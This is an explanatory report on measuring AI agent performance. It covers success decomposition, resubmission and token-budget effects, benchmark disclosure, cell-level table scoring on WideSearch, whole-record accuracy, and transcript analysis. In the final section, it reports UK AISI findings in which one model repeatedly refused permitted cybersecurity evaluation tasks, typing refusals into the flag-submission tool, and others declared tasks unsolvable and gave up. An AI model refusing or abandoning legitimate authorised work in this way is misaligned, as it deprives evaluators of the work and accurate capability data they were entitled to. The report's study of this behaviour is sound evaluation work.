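Leaving aside tasks solved only once, the success rate is reach times average reliability. Suppose an old model solves four tasks out of ten, each in half of its runs, for a success rate of 20%. A new model could double this by solving eight tasks half the time, or by solving the same four every time. A developer would want to know which, because only the model that solves eight tasks can do anything the old one couldn't.

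McFadyen and colleagues fitted a trend across model release dates for each measure. The table shows the fitted change from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty, with the efficiency coefficients converted from logarithms to percentages.

| Benchmark | Reach, in points | Reliability, in points | Output tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | No clear change |
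| Cyber CTFs | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| HLE | +19 | +22 | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | No clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |

The researchers conclude that newer models improved mainly in reach and reliability. This fits the table as a whole, but the 75% saving on the cyber tasks is also substantial.

Each efficiency figure covers only the tasks that the model can solve, and newer models solve harder tasks, so the comparison could understate their savings. McFadyen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on tasks that every model solved. The saving on the cyber tasks was still about 60%. Only four FrontierMath tasks qualified, too few to analyse.

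These figures all compare models across the full token budget, so they don't show whether extra tokens help a given model mostly by letting it solve new tasks or by making it more reliable on tasks it can already solve. Averages also hide the tasks on which newer models do worse than their predecessors. According to the July post, these make up roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. AISI described the paper behind that estimate as forthcoming.

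### Credit for the best of many answers

The curves count a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct. Counting all submissions instead of only the first raised success by 17.3 points on HLE, 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, 14.2 on HealthBench, 10.4 on TerminalBench and 6.4 on FrontierMath. In the runs without feedback, neither the agent nor a user would know which answer to keep.

McFadyen and colleagues checked this by rescoring the no-feedback runs on only the first or last submission. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where agents often replaced a good answer with a worse one. They report no fall on SWE-Bench Pro, but this can be true only of the last submission, because resubmitting without feedback added 12.7 points there. The findings about larger budgets held under all three scoring rules, so the generous rule seems to raise the curves more than it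 changes their shape.

HealthBench gained 14.2 points from resubmission but only 0.3 from a larger token budget. Agents got 90% of the resubmission gain within three submissions, which probably fell within the first 16,000 tokens. The two gains were also measured differently, with the first based on the number of answers above a threshold and the second on average points.

A curve that tracks the best result so far can never fall. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) used a more realistic measure in *MLE-bench*, which tests agents on 75 past machine learning competitions. They let an agent built on GPT-4o work for 100 hours per competition and graded its preferred solution every hour. A user who stopped the agent at that hour would receive this solution, even if an earlier one was better. The number of medals rose overall but sometimes dropped, because the agent's method of choosing its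 best solution was imperfect.

Feedback made the most difference on HLE. A larger budget raised the score by 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without, and the 11.9 points in the table is the average of the two. Feedback is realistic for tasks with automatic checks, such as software tests or a hidden string that the agent has to find. But people who need an agent to answer an expert question usually can't tell it whether its answer is right. For them, 8.3 points is the better estimate, and even that assumes they can pick out the right answer. Feedback helped a little on SWE-Bench Pro and had no significant effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks.

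An evaluator can also split a fixed number of tokens across several shorter runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs, each a tenth as long, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. Ten short runs raised the success rate from 41.7% to 60.6% on HLE but only from 67.3% to 70.1% on SWE-Bench Pro. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. A curve from single runs can therefore level off even when splitting the same tokens across shorter runs would solve more tasks.

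Repeated attempts also give an LLM judge more chances to pass a wrong answer. McFadyen and colleagues had two stronger models regrade a sample from HLE and found one false pass among 2,186 wrong answers, so judging errors can't explain a gain of 19 points.

### When long runs predict short ones

An evaluator who has run agents to 50 million tokens can read the curve at 2.5 million without rerunning them. AISI did something similar for its time horizons, using success rates that count only successes within a given number of tokens. METR (2026) points out that such a reading matches separate runs at the lower limit only if the agent's actions depend on what has already happened and not on what it expects. An agent that knows it has 2.5 million tokens might choose a simpler method, skip checks or submit sooner.

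*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents adapt to a limit they are told about. The main experiment used a small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, to repair 136 short Python programs, with four runs per program in each condition. The limit of 1,532 tokens allowed about two attempts.

| Condition | Programs repaired |
|---|---|
| No limit except a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens | 73.5% |
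| Limit enforced, nothing said about it | 53.5% |
| Limit enforced and announced | 57.9% |
| Limit enforced, with an unrelated sentence in the prompt | 60.7% |

Telling the agent its token limit didn't clearly help more than an unrelated sentence saying that its task was one of a batch. Compared with adding neither sentence, announcing the limit raised scores by 4.4 points and the unrelated sentence raised them by 7.2. The difference was −2.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.2 to +0.7. A running count of the remaining tokens didn't help either. If agents ignore their limit like this, cutting off long runs should predict the results of runs with a short limit fairly well. A direct test would compare the first 1,532 tokens of the unlimited runs with the runs that had the limit.

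Other agents do adapt. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes agents that changed strategy when they could see how many tool calls they had left, and got better results with fewer resources. Without that information, an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro used up its budget on direct searches and failed to answer correctly. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) reports that agents often exceed a budget stated in the prompt, but that training with a reward for staying within budget teaches them to adjust, even to new budgets.

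Curves from long runs are most reliable for agents that don't know their token limit or don't respond to it. The curves will probably underestimate how well an agent trained to plan around a budget performs under a short limit that it knows about. Evaluators can check this by running a sample of tasks at the shorter limit and comparing the results with the curve.

### What benchmark papers disclose

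Readers can't make any of these adjustments unless they know the budget. McFadyen and colleagues collected 61 papers, model announcements and leaderboards that describe evaluations on the seven benchmarks. Of these, 42 didn't report a token limit, 47 didn't report a time limit and 57 didn't report a limit on turns. Twenty-eight didn't report how many answers an agent could submit.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored papers on a wider range of details. The five fields were the exact version of the benchmark, the scaffold and its environment, the model settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. A field earned 1 point if the paper disclosed it, 0.5 if partly and 0 if not. The average was 0.38 for eight agent benchmarks and 0.66 for four older benchmarks without agents, to which the scaffold field didn't apply.

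AgentBench scored highest among the agent papers, at 0.70. It was the only one to earn full marks for its breakdown of failures, because it included a table of how runs ended. SWE-bench and GAIA, a test of general assistants, scored lowest, at 0.20 each. No agent paper received any points for cost.

MLE-bench's zero for cost is wrong. Chan and colleagues report that one pass through the 75 competitions with OpenAI's o1-preview took an average of 127.5 million input tokens and 15.0 million output tokens. The audit's rules accept token counts as disclosure, but Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored this paper from its abstract and the project's README file because the full text failed to load in the format they used. Full marks for cost would raise MLE-bench from 0.30 to 0.50 and the average for agent papers from 0.38 to 0.40. Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks,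 the same way, so its 0.30 may also be too low.

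## Accuracy cell by cell: the WideSearch tables

A pass/fail check gives an answer with one mistake the same score as an answer with a thousand. If the answer is a table, an evaluator can also score it row by row and cell by cell, which shows how close a failed run came and what it got wrong. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores agents this way on 200 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, that require filling a table with facts from the web.

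One WideSearch question asks for every Taylor Swift concert between January 2010 and May 2025, with the date, tour, country, city and venue. The correct table has 533 rows and 2,665 cells. Tables average about 940 cells for the English questions and 2,000 for the Chinese ones. Most individual facts are easy to find, but there are a lot of them. On a sample of 100 questions, people needed an average of 2.3 hours and 44 web pages per question.

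### From a table to three scores

The scoring program processes each answer in four steps:

1. It checks the syntax. If it can't read the table, or the columns aren't the required ones, the answer scores zero on every measure. Small differences in the wording of column names don't matter.
2. It aligns the rows. Every question has a key, which is one or more columns that identify a row, such as the date of a concert. The program pairs rows that have the same key, after a language model has matched different spellings of the same name. Rows left without a partner are either missing or superfluous.
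3. It compares the cells of each pair. Depending on the column, it requires an exact match, allows a small numerical difference, recognises different date formats or web addresses, or asks an LLM judge whether two entries mean the same thing.
4. It calculates the scores. The success rate is the share of tables that are entirely correct. Row F1 counts a row as right only if all its cells are right, and item F1 counts every cell separately.

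If an answer gives g items, the correct table requires r, and c of the given items are right, precision is c/g, recall is c/r, and F1 simplifies to

F1 = 2c / (g + r)

In a made-up example that is much easier than the real questions, an agent has to list the five Nordic countries with each country's capital, currency and the year it joined NATO. The agent returns four rows.

| Country (key) | Capital | Currency | Joined NATO | Result |
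|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Copenhagen | Krone | 1949 | Right |
| Norway | Oslo | Krone | 1949 | Right |
| Finland | Helsinki | Euro | 2024 | Wrong year (2023 is correct) |
| Estonia | Tallinn | Euro | 2004 | Not a Nordic country |

Iceland and Sweden are missing. All four cells in the Estonian row are true, but they count as wrong because the row doesn't belong in the table.

| | Right | Given | Required | Precision | Recall | F1 |
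|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | 2 | 4 | 5 | 50% | 40% | 44% |
| Cells | 11 | 16 | 20 | 69% | 55% | 61% |

The table fails the pass/fail check, but a developer can use the other numbers to decide what to fix. Adding the two missing countries would raise item F1 to 86%, while deleting Estonia and correcting Finland would raise it only to 75%.

### What the 2025 agents left out

Wong and colleagues ran each question four times. They tested models working alone, models that could split the question among parallel sub-agents, and commercial assistants with web browsing. The table shows some of the results, which are now of historical interest.

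| | Success rate | Row F1 | Item F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 with sub-agents | 5.1% | 37.8% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with sub-agents | 3.6% | 38.5% | 62.2% |
| OpenAI o3 alone | 4.5% | 34.0% | 52.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 2.3% | 31.7% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, commercial assistant | 4.3% | 36.6% | 59.1% |
| One person working alone | 20.0% | 69.2% | 82.4% |

The o3 system with sub-agents had the highest success rate, but Claude with sub-agents got more of the cells right. The success rates are based on very few perfect tables. Out of 800 runs, o3 produced 41 and Claude 29. The whole difference came from the English questions, since each system had 11 perfect tables in Chinese. The difference could easily be chance, because runs on the same question tend to succeed or fail together and o3's 41 successes came from only 19 questions. Claude's lead in item F1 is probably more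 reliable, as it draws on every table and appears in both languages. The conference version of *WideSearch* (Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a best success rate of 7%.

Recall was lower than precision for all 17 systems. On average, 67% of the cells that o3 with sub-agents supplied were right, but it found only 55% of the required ones. For Claude with sub-agents, the figures were 69% and 60%. This suggests that omissions were the largest problem. It also helps explain why sub-agents were useful, since they raised Claude's recall by five points and its precision by only one.

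The transcripts include examples of agents leaving things out. One question asked for a table of the top five universities in each of five subjects, with eight columns that included application deadlines and fees. The agent searched only for the subject rankings, which could support three of the eight columns. That was enough for some credit in item F1 but not for a single correct row. In another run, the agent gave up on a table of economic growth in African countries after one broad search. Other errors lower precision, as when an agent took an admission requirement from the University of Houston's website and entered it for Harvard.

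The human scores come from ten people who each answered two questions alone, with any tools and as much time as they wanted. Four of their 20 tables were perfect, so the 20% is a rough figure. Wong and colleagues write that several people checking each other's work can get close to 100%. But they used the same kind of cross-checking to produce the reference tables used for grading, so that isn't an independent test.

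WideSearch also ran the model Kimi K2 up to 128 times per question and kept the best score for each question. Item F1 rose to almost 80%, while fewer than 20% of questions had even one perfect table. Picking the best run requires knowing the correct answers, so a user couldn't get these scores in practice.

To test the scoring program, experts checked the cells of 200 answers, one for each question. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the program agreed with them 98.0% of the time, and agreement was similar with three other judges. Agreement on other answers may be somewhat lower, because Wong and colleagues had already revised the questions and the correct tables until the program and human experts agreed at least 95% on a sample answer. In a table of 1,000 cells, 2% disagreement is about 20 cells, which hardly affects item F1, but a single cell wrongly marked as an error is enough to fail a perfect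 table.

### Newer scores and a second meaning of item F1

Scores on WideSearch have risen a lot since 2025. *SearchOS-V1* (2026), which describes a system of cooperating search agents, reports an item F1 of 80.3% and a row F1 of 56.5%. The system's precision over cells is 83.9% and its recall is 79.7%, so omissions are now a much smaller problem. In August, OpenRouter (2026), a company that sells access to many models, measured an item F1 of 84.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, slightly above the 82.4% that people reached on their 20 questions.

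Some papers report only item F1. *FALCA* (2026), a paper on training search agents, does so for the English half of the benchmark. An English-only score isn't comparable with one for all 200 questions because the English tables are smaller. In 2025, o3 with sub-agents had an item F1 of 64% on the English questions and 50% on the Chinese ones.

Jeong (2026), in *Ko-WideSearch*, built a similar test with 228 Korean tables and ran 20 agents on it. One task is to list all low-cost airlines operating in Korea, with their parent company, launch year, hub and number of aircraft. Jeong describes the measures as those of WideSearch, but Jeong's item F1 covers only the keys, which in this task are the airline names. A separate column F1 covers the other cells in the rows that the agent found.

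In the Nordic example, the answer lists four countries, three of which belong in the table, and the table requires five. Jeong's item F1 would be 2 × 3/(4 + 5), or 67%, instead of 61%, and the wrong year for Finland would not affect it.

| | Readable tables | Tables fully correct | Row F1 | Keys ("Item-F1") | Other cells ("Column-F1") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 19.3% | 53.7% | 92.8% | 74.3% |
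| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 15.8% | 51.6% | 94.6% | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 87.3% | 12.3% | 45.0% | 80.4% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.2% | 5.7% | 33.3% | 82.3% | 55.9% |
| Solar-Open-2-preview | 62.7% | 9.7% | 24.4% | 44.0% | 33.3% |

Comparing GPT-5.5's 92.8% with Claude Sonnet 4's 62.2% on WideSearch would greatly overstate the progress. Keys are a fifth to a third of the columns in a typical table, so GPT-5.5 would probably score around 75% to 80% under the original definition. The success rates aren't comparable either, because the Korean tables are much smaller, averaging 19 rows and 64 non-key cells.

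Ko-WideSearch's separate measures help diagnose where an agent fails. Claude Opus 4.7 got the set of rows substantially wrong in 18% of tables. In another 66%, the rows were essentially right but at least one cell was wrong. A developer improving this agent should therefore focus on how it looks up and checks individual values. GPT-5.4-nano, a much smaller model, more often failed to find the right rows.

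Agents scored lower on wider tables but not on longer ones. Row F1, averaged over all agents, was 43.5% in the easiest group, where tables typically have three columns, and 23.4% in the hardest, where they typically have seven. It was about 35% both for tables of 8 to 15 rows and for tables of more than 30. A row counts as correct only if all its columns are right, regardless of how many other rows the table has.

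Jeong also checked whether the scoring was too strict about wording. An LLM judge reviewed cells the program had marked wrong and accepted those that meant the same as the correct entry. This raised row F1 by 0.8 to 4.9 points for the nine models reported, so most of the errors were real.

Solar-Open-2-preview produced more perfect tables than GPT-5.4-mini despite a lower row F1. Jeong, whose company develops Solar, attributes this to Solar's success on a few short tables. Formatting may be another reason, because Solar often wrote its findings as prose or a list, which scores zero. Dividing row F1 by the share of readable tables gives 39% for Solar and 34% for GPT-5.4-mini. Solar may have used the right format mainly on easier tasks, but a developer should still fix the format first.

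### From one field to a whole record

An agent can get a high proportion of cells right and still produce very few perfect tables. If a record has m fields, each right with probability p, and errors in different fields are independent, the whole record is right with probability p^m.

| Accuracy per field | 10 fields | 100 fields | 1,000 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically 0 |
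| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The average WideSearch table has about 1,470 cells. By this formula, an agent would need 99.95% accuracy per cell to have an even chance of getting the whole table right.

Independence is a strong assumption. Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026), in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, start from a formula that doesn't require it:

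P(record right) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₘ

Here qᵢ is the probability that field i is right if all the fields before it are right. The product equals p^m when every qᵢ equals p. But errors often have a common cause, such as a misread document. If the first fields of a record are right, the agent has probably read the document correctly, so the next field is more likely than average to be right. The share of records that are completely right is then higher than p^m.

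The average accuracy per field, p, only loosely limits whole-record accuracy, the share of records with every field correct. If each record has m fields, whole-record accuracy is at most p and at least 1 − m(1 − p), or zero if that is negative. With 100 fields and 99% accuracy per field, it can be anywhere from 0% to 99%. It is 0% if every record has exactly one wrong field, and 99% if one record in a hundred has every field wrong and the rest are entirely correct.

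Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, report both kinds of accuracy on four tasks in which GPT-5, working without tools, extracts information from a text or table. Their results can be used to check the formula.

| Source of the information | Fields | Fields right (p) | Prediction (p^m) | Records fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
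| Financial news | 7 | 94.9% | 69% | 70% |
| Texts with personal data | 56 | 97.9% | 30% | 46% |
| Insurance claims | 4 | 76.7% | 35% | 30% |
| Data tables | 7 | 95.6% | 73% | 76% |

The prediction is good for two of the three smaller forms and much too low for the form with 56 fields. It is too high for the insurance claims, possibly because some fields are harder than others. For example, if two independent fields have accuracies of 100% and 50%, the prediction from their 75% average is 0.75², or 56%, but both are right only 50% of the time. The error on the insurance claims could also be chance, since the published accuracies suggest that this dataset has only 30 documents.

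Petrov and colleagues tested newer models on a revised version of the same insurance claims. GPT-5.4 had a field-level F1 of 95.2% and got 34% of the claims completely right. GPT-5 got almost the same share completely right, but its field-level score was 76.7%. The two field scores are counted differently. Goh and Mueller use four large fields, each containing several values, and mark a field wrong if any of its values is wrong, whereas Petrov and colleagues count each value separately. Papers therefore need to define "field".

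Small differences per field can also matter a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's field F1 on these claims was 97.2%, just two points above GPT-5.4's, and it got 62% of the claims completely right.

### Errors that come together

Ko-WideSearch shows how far the formula can be off. GPT-5.5 got 74.3% of the non-key cells right. Every table has at least eight such cells, so if errors were independent, at most about 9% of tables (0.743⁸) would be perfect. GPT-5.5 got 19.3% of them perfect, so its errors must be concentrated in some tables.

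Hippocratic AI's agents, which are in everyday use, talk to patients by phone and enter their answers in a form. In the company's own audits, people checked every field in a random 2.5% of calls. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) reports errors per field and per call for two periods in late 2025. It doesn't give the number of fields per call, so the last two rows of the table assume 20.

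| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Fields that needed correction | 0.117% | 0.17% |
| Calls with at least one such field | 0.58% | 0.44% |
| Calls with an error if errors were independent (20 fields) | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Wrong fields per affected call (20 fields) | 4.0 | 7.7 |

The share of wrong fields rose by almost half between the two periods, while the share of calls with an error fell by a quarter. If the number of fields per form stayed the same, the number of wrong fields per affected call almost doubled. Unless the forms became much shorter, the errors were more concentrated in the second period. The assumption of 20 fields affects the values in the last two rows, but not this conclusion.

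Mukherjee and colleagues attribute 60% of the affected calls to speech recognition or to faults in the surrounding software, including calls where nobody had set up the form-filling function. A missing setup can make every field of a form wrong. Improving the model that extracts the answers wouldn't help with those calls.

A clinic can use the share of wrong fields to estimate how much correcting there is to do, and the share of affected calls to estimate how many patients have an error in their record. The second rate matters more if even one wrong entry could cause harm.

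### Unreadable outputs and one very large form

A per-field score also depends on how the scoring program treats outputs it can't read, and on how many fields each document contributes. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 35 PDF documents and asked for the contents in JSON, a format that programs can process. The models worked without an agent scaffold, but the scoring problem is the same. Only 4.6% of all fields passed, compared with 72.9% of fields in valid outputs.

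The two figures differ because Ferguson and colleagues count every field of an invalid output as a failure. Of the 210 outputs, 107 were valid, but they contained only about 1,160 of the 18,516 fields, or 6.3%. Multiplying 6.3% by 72.9% gives 4.6%.

Valid outputs contained so few fields because no model produced a valid output for any of the seven financial reports that companies had filed with the US stock market regulator. The form for these reports has 369 fields, while the other four forms have between 12 and 31. The seven reports make up a fifth of the documents but 84% of the fields, so the overall score mostly reflects this one form. Without it, 28.0% of fields passed.

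The same results give very different averages depending on what counts equally:

| What counts equally | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Every field | 4.6% |
| Every type of document | 21.6% |
| Every document | 25.1% |
| Every field, without the financial reports | 28.0% |

All four figures are correct, and the second and third are calculated from the published rates. A company that mainly processes financial reports should expect failure, while one that mainly processes loan agreements can expect much better results than any of these averages. Both would learn more from the results for each type of document.

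Accuracy in valid outputs is just as hard to interpret, because the valid outputs are mostly for the easier documents. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 80.4%, against 74.7% for Gemini 3 Flash. But only 13 of GPT-5's 35 outputs were valid, and 113 of its 123 correct fields came from loan agreements. The two models were almost equal on loan agreements, with 86.9% for GPT-5 and 85.4% for Gemini. Gemini got more fields right overall because it also produced valid outputs for many of the other documents.

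Some of the failures have little to do with reading documents. The two Claude models scored zero on loan agreements because their provider's software rejected PDFs of more than 100 pages. In 31 cases, an extra comma made the output invalid. Twenty of these were financial reports, where one comma lost the model credit for 369 fields. Evaluators could remove the commas with a simple program and rescore the outputs to see how accurate their contents are. Ferguson and colleagues warn against assuming that the accuracy would be anywhere near 72.9%.

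They also tried the providers' own mode for forcing the model to follow the required format. The share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%. All three providers rejected the résumé form as too complex, and there was still no valid output for the financial reports.

### When partial credit misleads

Whether partial credit makes sense depends on what people do with the result. A list of concerts with one wrong venue is still useful, and a reader can correct it. A payment order with the wrong account number is useless or harmful, even if the name, amount and date are right. For such records, evaluators should report the share that is completely right, or the share with all essential fields right if some fields are optional.

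Row F1 is suitable when people use each row separately, as when a job seeker goes through a list of vacancies. It's less suitable when someone wants to count the rows or total their values. A table that lists 95 of 100 companies, all described correctly, has a row F1 of 97%, but any total calculated from it will probably be wrong.

Partial credit can also come from cells that take little work. In the concert table, the tour name stays the same for long stretches of rows, so an agent that knows the rough dates of each tour can fill in most of that column without looking up individual concerts. Accuracy for each column would show whether a good item F1 depends on such cells.

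Still, evaluators can't rely on perfect results alone when these are rare. Jeong calls the share of perfect tables the truest measure but ranks agents by row F1, because most agents get fewer than one table in ten completely right and the differences between them are too small. Partial scores also show developers progress long before an agent produces its first perfect table.

People who check an agent's output before using it need to know how many records contain errors as well as how many fields are wrong. If 1% of the fields in 1,000 records of 20 fields each are wrong, there are 200 errors. They affect 200 records if each is in a different record, but only 20 if each affected record has ten. In Goh and Mueller's method for finding such records, a language model estimates how trustworthy each record and field is, so reviewers can start with the most doubtful ones.

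## What agents did in 6,390 cybersecurity attempts

Most of the measures so far depend on how a run ended and what answer the agent gave. Finding out what the agent did during the run requires analysing the transcript. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, published in October 2025, analyses 6,390 runs on cybersecurity tasks. One of the nine models refused the task in at least 30% of its runs, so its score was not a fair measure of its ability.

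### The test and its headline score

AISI tested nine models that two developers had released between February 2024 and May 2025. It anonymised them as A1 to A4 and B1 to B5, numbered from each developer's oldest to its newest. Each model made ten attempts at each of 71 tasks, 710 in all. The tasks were capture-the-flag puzzles (CTFs), in which the agent must find a hidden string, the flag.

The agent had five tools: a command line, Python, two tools for analysing compiled programs, and a tool for submitting flags, with no limit on submissions. A run ended when the agent submitted the right flag, exceeded its context window or used 2.5 million tokens. The agent couldn't end a run by giving up, because the scaffold prompted the model to continue whenever it wrote a message without calling a tool.

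The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, two to four times as many as the models from early 2024.

### From reading to counting

AISI's researchers first read failed transcripts from ten tasks. They noticed that B4 and B5 refused some tasks outright, while A1, B2 and B3 made an attempt and then gave up. A4 wavered between approaches, and B1 kept repeating the same tool calls. The researchers then measured how common such behaviour was, roughly in the order of this table.

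| Measure | Definition | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript length | Number of messages in a run | Most runs had 100 to 800 messages; about 30% of B4's had around 800 |
| Message types | Shares of messages from the model, the tools and the scaffold | B1 to B3 needed many reminders to continue; B4 received many notices of a wrong flag |
| Tool call rate | Share of the model's messages that contain a tool call | Below 75% for B1, B2 and B3 |
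| Commentary length | Characters of visible text per message, apart from tool calls | Median of nearly 1,000 for A1, B2 and B3, and 100 or less for the others |
| Choice of tool | Number of calls to each tool | B4 called the submit tool about 60,000 times |
| Reasoning rate | Share of the model's messages that include hidden reasoning | A3 and A4 hardly used reasoning |
| Keyword search | Share of runs that contain a phrase at least once | B4 and B5 often refused or triggered policy warnings |
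| LLM labels | Share of the model's messages in which an LLM judge finds a given statement | B1 to B3 often declared the task unsolvable or asked for help |

A run ends when the agent submits the right flag, so most transcripts with fewer than 100 messages were successes. AISI found no runs with only one message from the model, which would have suggested a lucky guess or a broken grader.

The reasoning rate helps check whether models reasoned as much as their settings would suggest. AISI set reasoning to "high" for every model that offered it, yet A3 and A4 rarely reasoned before acting.

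### The model that submitted its refusals

B4's problem first became obvious from the length of its transcripts. In its runs of around 800 messages, the researchers found that 95% of the model's messages were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered this sentence in the submit tool, as if it were a flag. The scaffold replied that the submission was incorrect, and B4 refused again.

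The 60,000 calls to the submit tool average about 85 per run, and refusals probably account for most of them. If each refusal took three messages (the model's, the tool's reply and the scaffold's notice), 30% of B4's runs would contain about 54,000 refusals. According to a figure caption in the post, B1 made 80% of its tool calls to the submit tool. "B1" is apparently a mistake for "B4", since every other model except A2 mostly used the command line, according to the same caption.

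The tool call rate did not reveal the problem. B4's rate was close to 100%, as high as the rates of models that worked properly, because a refusal typed into the submit tool counts as a tool call. Evaluators therefore need to count calls to each tool separately, and they shouldn't treat calls to a tool that does no work on the task as evidence of effort.

AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 could solve tasks it hadn't attempted, and that B4's score might have been much higher without the refusals. How much higher depends on how the refusals were spread across tasks. Suppose B4 could solve a certain task in 20% of the runs in which it tried. Its chance of at least one success would be 89% in ten attempts and 79% in seven, so three refusals would lower that chance by only about 10 percentage points. But if B4 refused about 21 of the 71 tasks in all ten runs, it would have no chance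 of solving any of them.

Some evidence suggests that B4 refused tasks it would have failed anyway. The researchers plotted one run per model for each of ten tasks that no model had solved, and B4 hardly used the command line or Python in seven of its ten runs. If B4 refused hard tasks more often than easy ones, the refusals may not have lowered its score much. Ten runs are too few to settle this, but AISI could check by counting B4's refusals on each task and comparing them with the other models' success on that task.

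Whether refusals are a fault also depends on the purpose of the test. A test of how the released model responds to hacking requests should count them as part of the result. AISI wanted to know what the models were capable of, so a refused run is missing data. If a model succeeds in 35% of its runs and refuses another 30%, its success rate without refusals could be anywhere from 35% to 65%.

The keyword search found the phrase "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" in 30% of B4's runs and 10% of B5's, and a warning about the developer's usage policy in 31% of B5's runs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter summary of the same study, instead reports refusals in 10% of one agent's attempts and policy warnings in 30% of another's. According to the full post, both figures are for B5. The summary leaves out the refusals in 30% of B4's runs. The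 full post is the better source because it gives the model and search phrase for each figure.

B5 was one of the two models behind the headline figure of 55%, so that figure may be too low as well. But a single warning doesn't mean the whole run was lost. To estimate the effect, an evaluator would have to check what B5 did after each warning.

### Models that gave up

B1, B2 and B3 had tool call rates below 75%, and according to the summary, two agents were below 50%. On tasks they failed, 20% to 60% of their messages declared the task unsolvable, asked for more information or gave the user instructions. This share can be called the resignation rate. A1 also gave up on some tasks.

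The tool call rate and the resignation rate are linked almost by definition. A model that writes a farewell usually doesn't call a tool in the same message. The scaffold then prompts it to continue, which often leads to another farewell. Suppose an agent makes 100 tool calls, one per message, and then gives up. If the run ended there, its tool call rate would be 99%. If the scaffold prompted it another 99 times and it made no more tool calls, the rate would be 50%, although the agent had done the same work.

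A low rate can therefore mean that the agent used its tools well and then stopped, or that it used them poorly throughout. The researchers distinguished these cases by plotting messages in order. For A1, B2 and B3, long messages became more common as the run went on, and tool calls stopped in the same places, which fits with the agent giving up. Counting the tool calls an agent makes before it first stops making them could show the same thing for every run.

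Evaluators should also check whether the agent had a good reason to give up. A1's final message cited a lack of access to the program it was supposed to analyse. If the program was missing and the task could not be solved without it, the test was broken and the run should not count against the model. Otherwise, the run counts as a failure.

AISI suggests that changing the instructions or reminders might raise the tool call rates. But more calls wouldn't necessarily mean more solved tasks, and later tests in offices and booking systems show that agents can also make too many calls.

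### Which findings are solid

The finding about B4 is well supported because transcript length, tool counts and a keyword search all support it, and none of them depends on an LLM judge. The resignation rates are less certain because GPT-4.1 labelled each message separately and the researchers only spot-checked its labels.

They also labelled only a small part of the data, drawn from ten tasks that no model had solved and ten solved ones. Labelling 90 failed runs cost about £300. At that rate, labelling all 6,390 runs would have cost up to £21,000, though probably less because successful runs are shorter.

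The judge read the models' commentary but not their hidden reasoning or, apparently, their tool calls. B5 left more than 75% of its commentary messages empty, and the judge was instructed to label an empty message as not containing the statement. AISI reports that B5 almost never triggered any of the labels, but a model that gave up without saying so would get the same result.

AISI also did not test whether fixing the problems would raise the scores. That would require repairing the fault and rerunning the tasks. Transluce did this on InterCode, another agent benchmark, after finding, with its analysis tool Docent, that agents had tried to use software packages missing from the test environment. A first experiment for B4 could be to reword the instructions and rerun only the tasks it refused.

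### Checking an LLM label against human labels

An evaluator can check how reliable an LLM judge is by having people label a sample of the same transcripts without seeing the judge's labels. Comparing the two sets of labels gives the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of cases with the behaviour that it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of cases without the behaviour that it leaves unflagged.

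In one comparison from *CheckerBench* (2026), a test in which agents write programs that search code for bugs, Claude Opus 5 and three people judged whether 100 bug warnings were false alarms. By majority vote, the people found 23 false alarms. Claude flagged 21 of these and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 77 warnings, giving it a sensitivity of 91%, a specificity of 96% and a precision of 87.5%.

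A judge with the same error rates does much worse on a rare behaviour. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 runs contain it:

| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 38 | 56 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 942 | 944 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The judge is right about 96% of the runs, but two thirds of its flags are wrong. An evaluator who just counted the flags would report a rate of 5.6% instead of 2%. Overall agreement doesn't reveal these false flags, because a judge that never flagged anything would be right about 98% of the runs.

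Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that imperfect judges tend to overstate low rates and understate high ones. They recommend an established correction:

true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.056 + 0.961 − 1) / (0.913 + 0.961 − 1), or about 2%.

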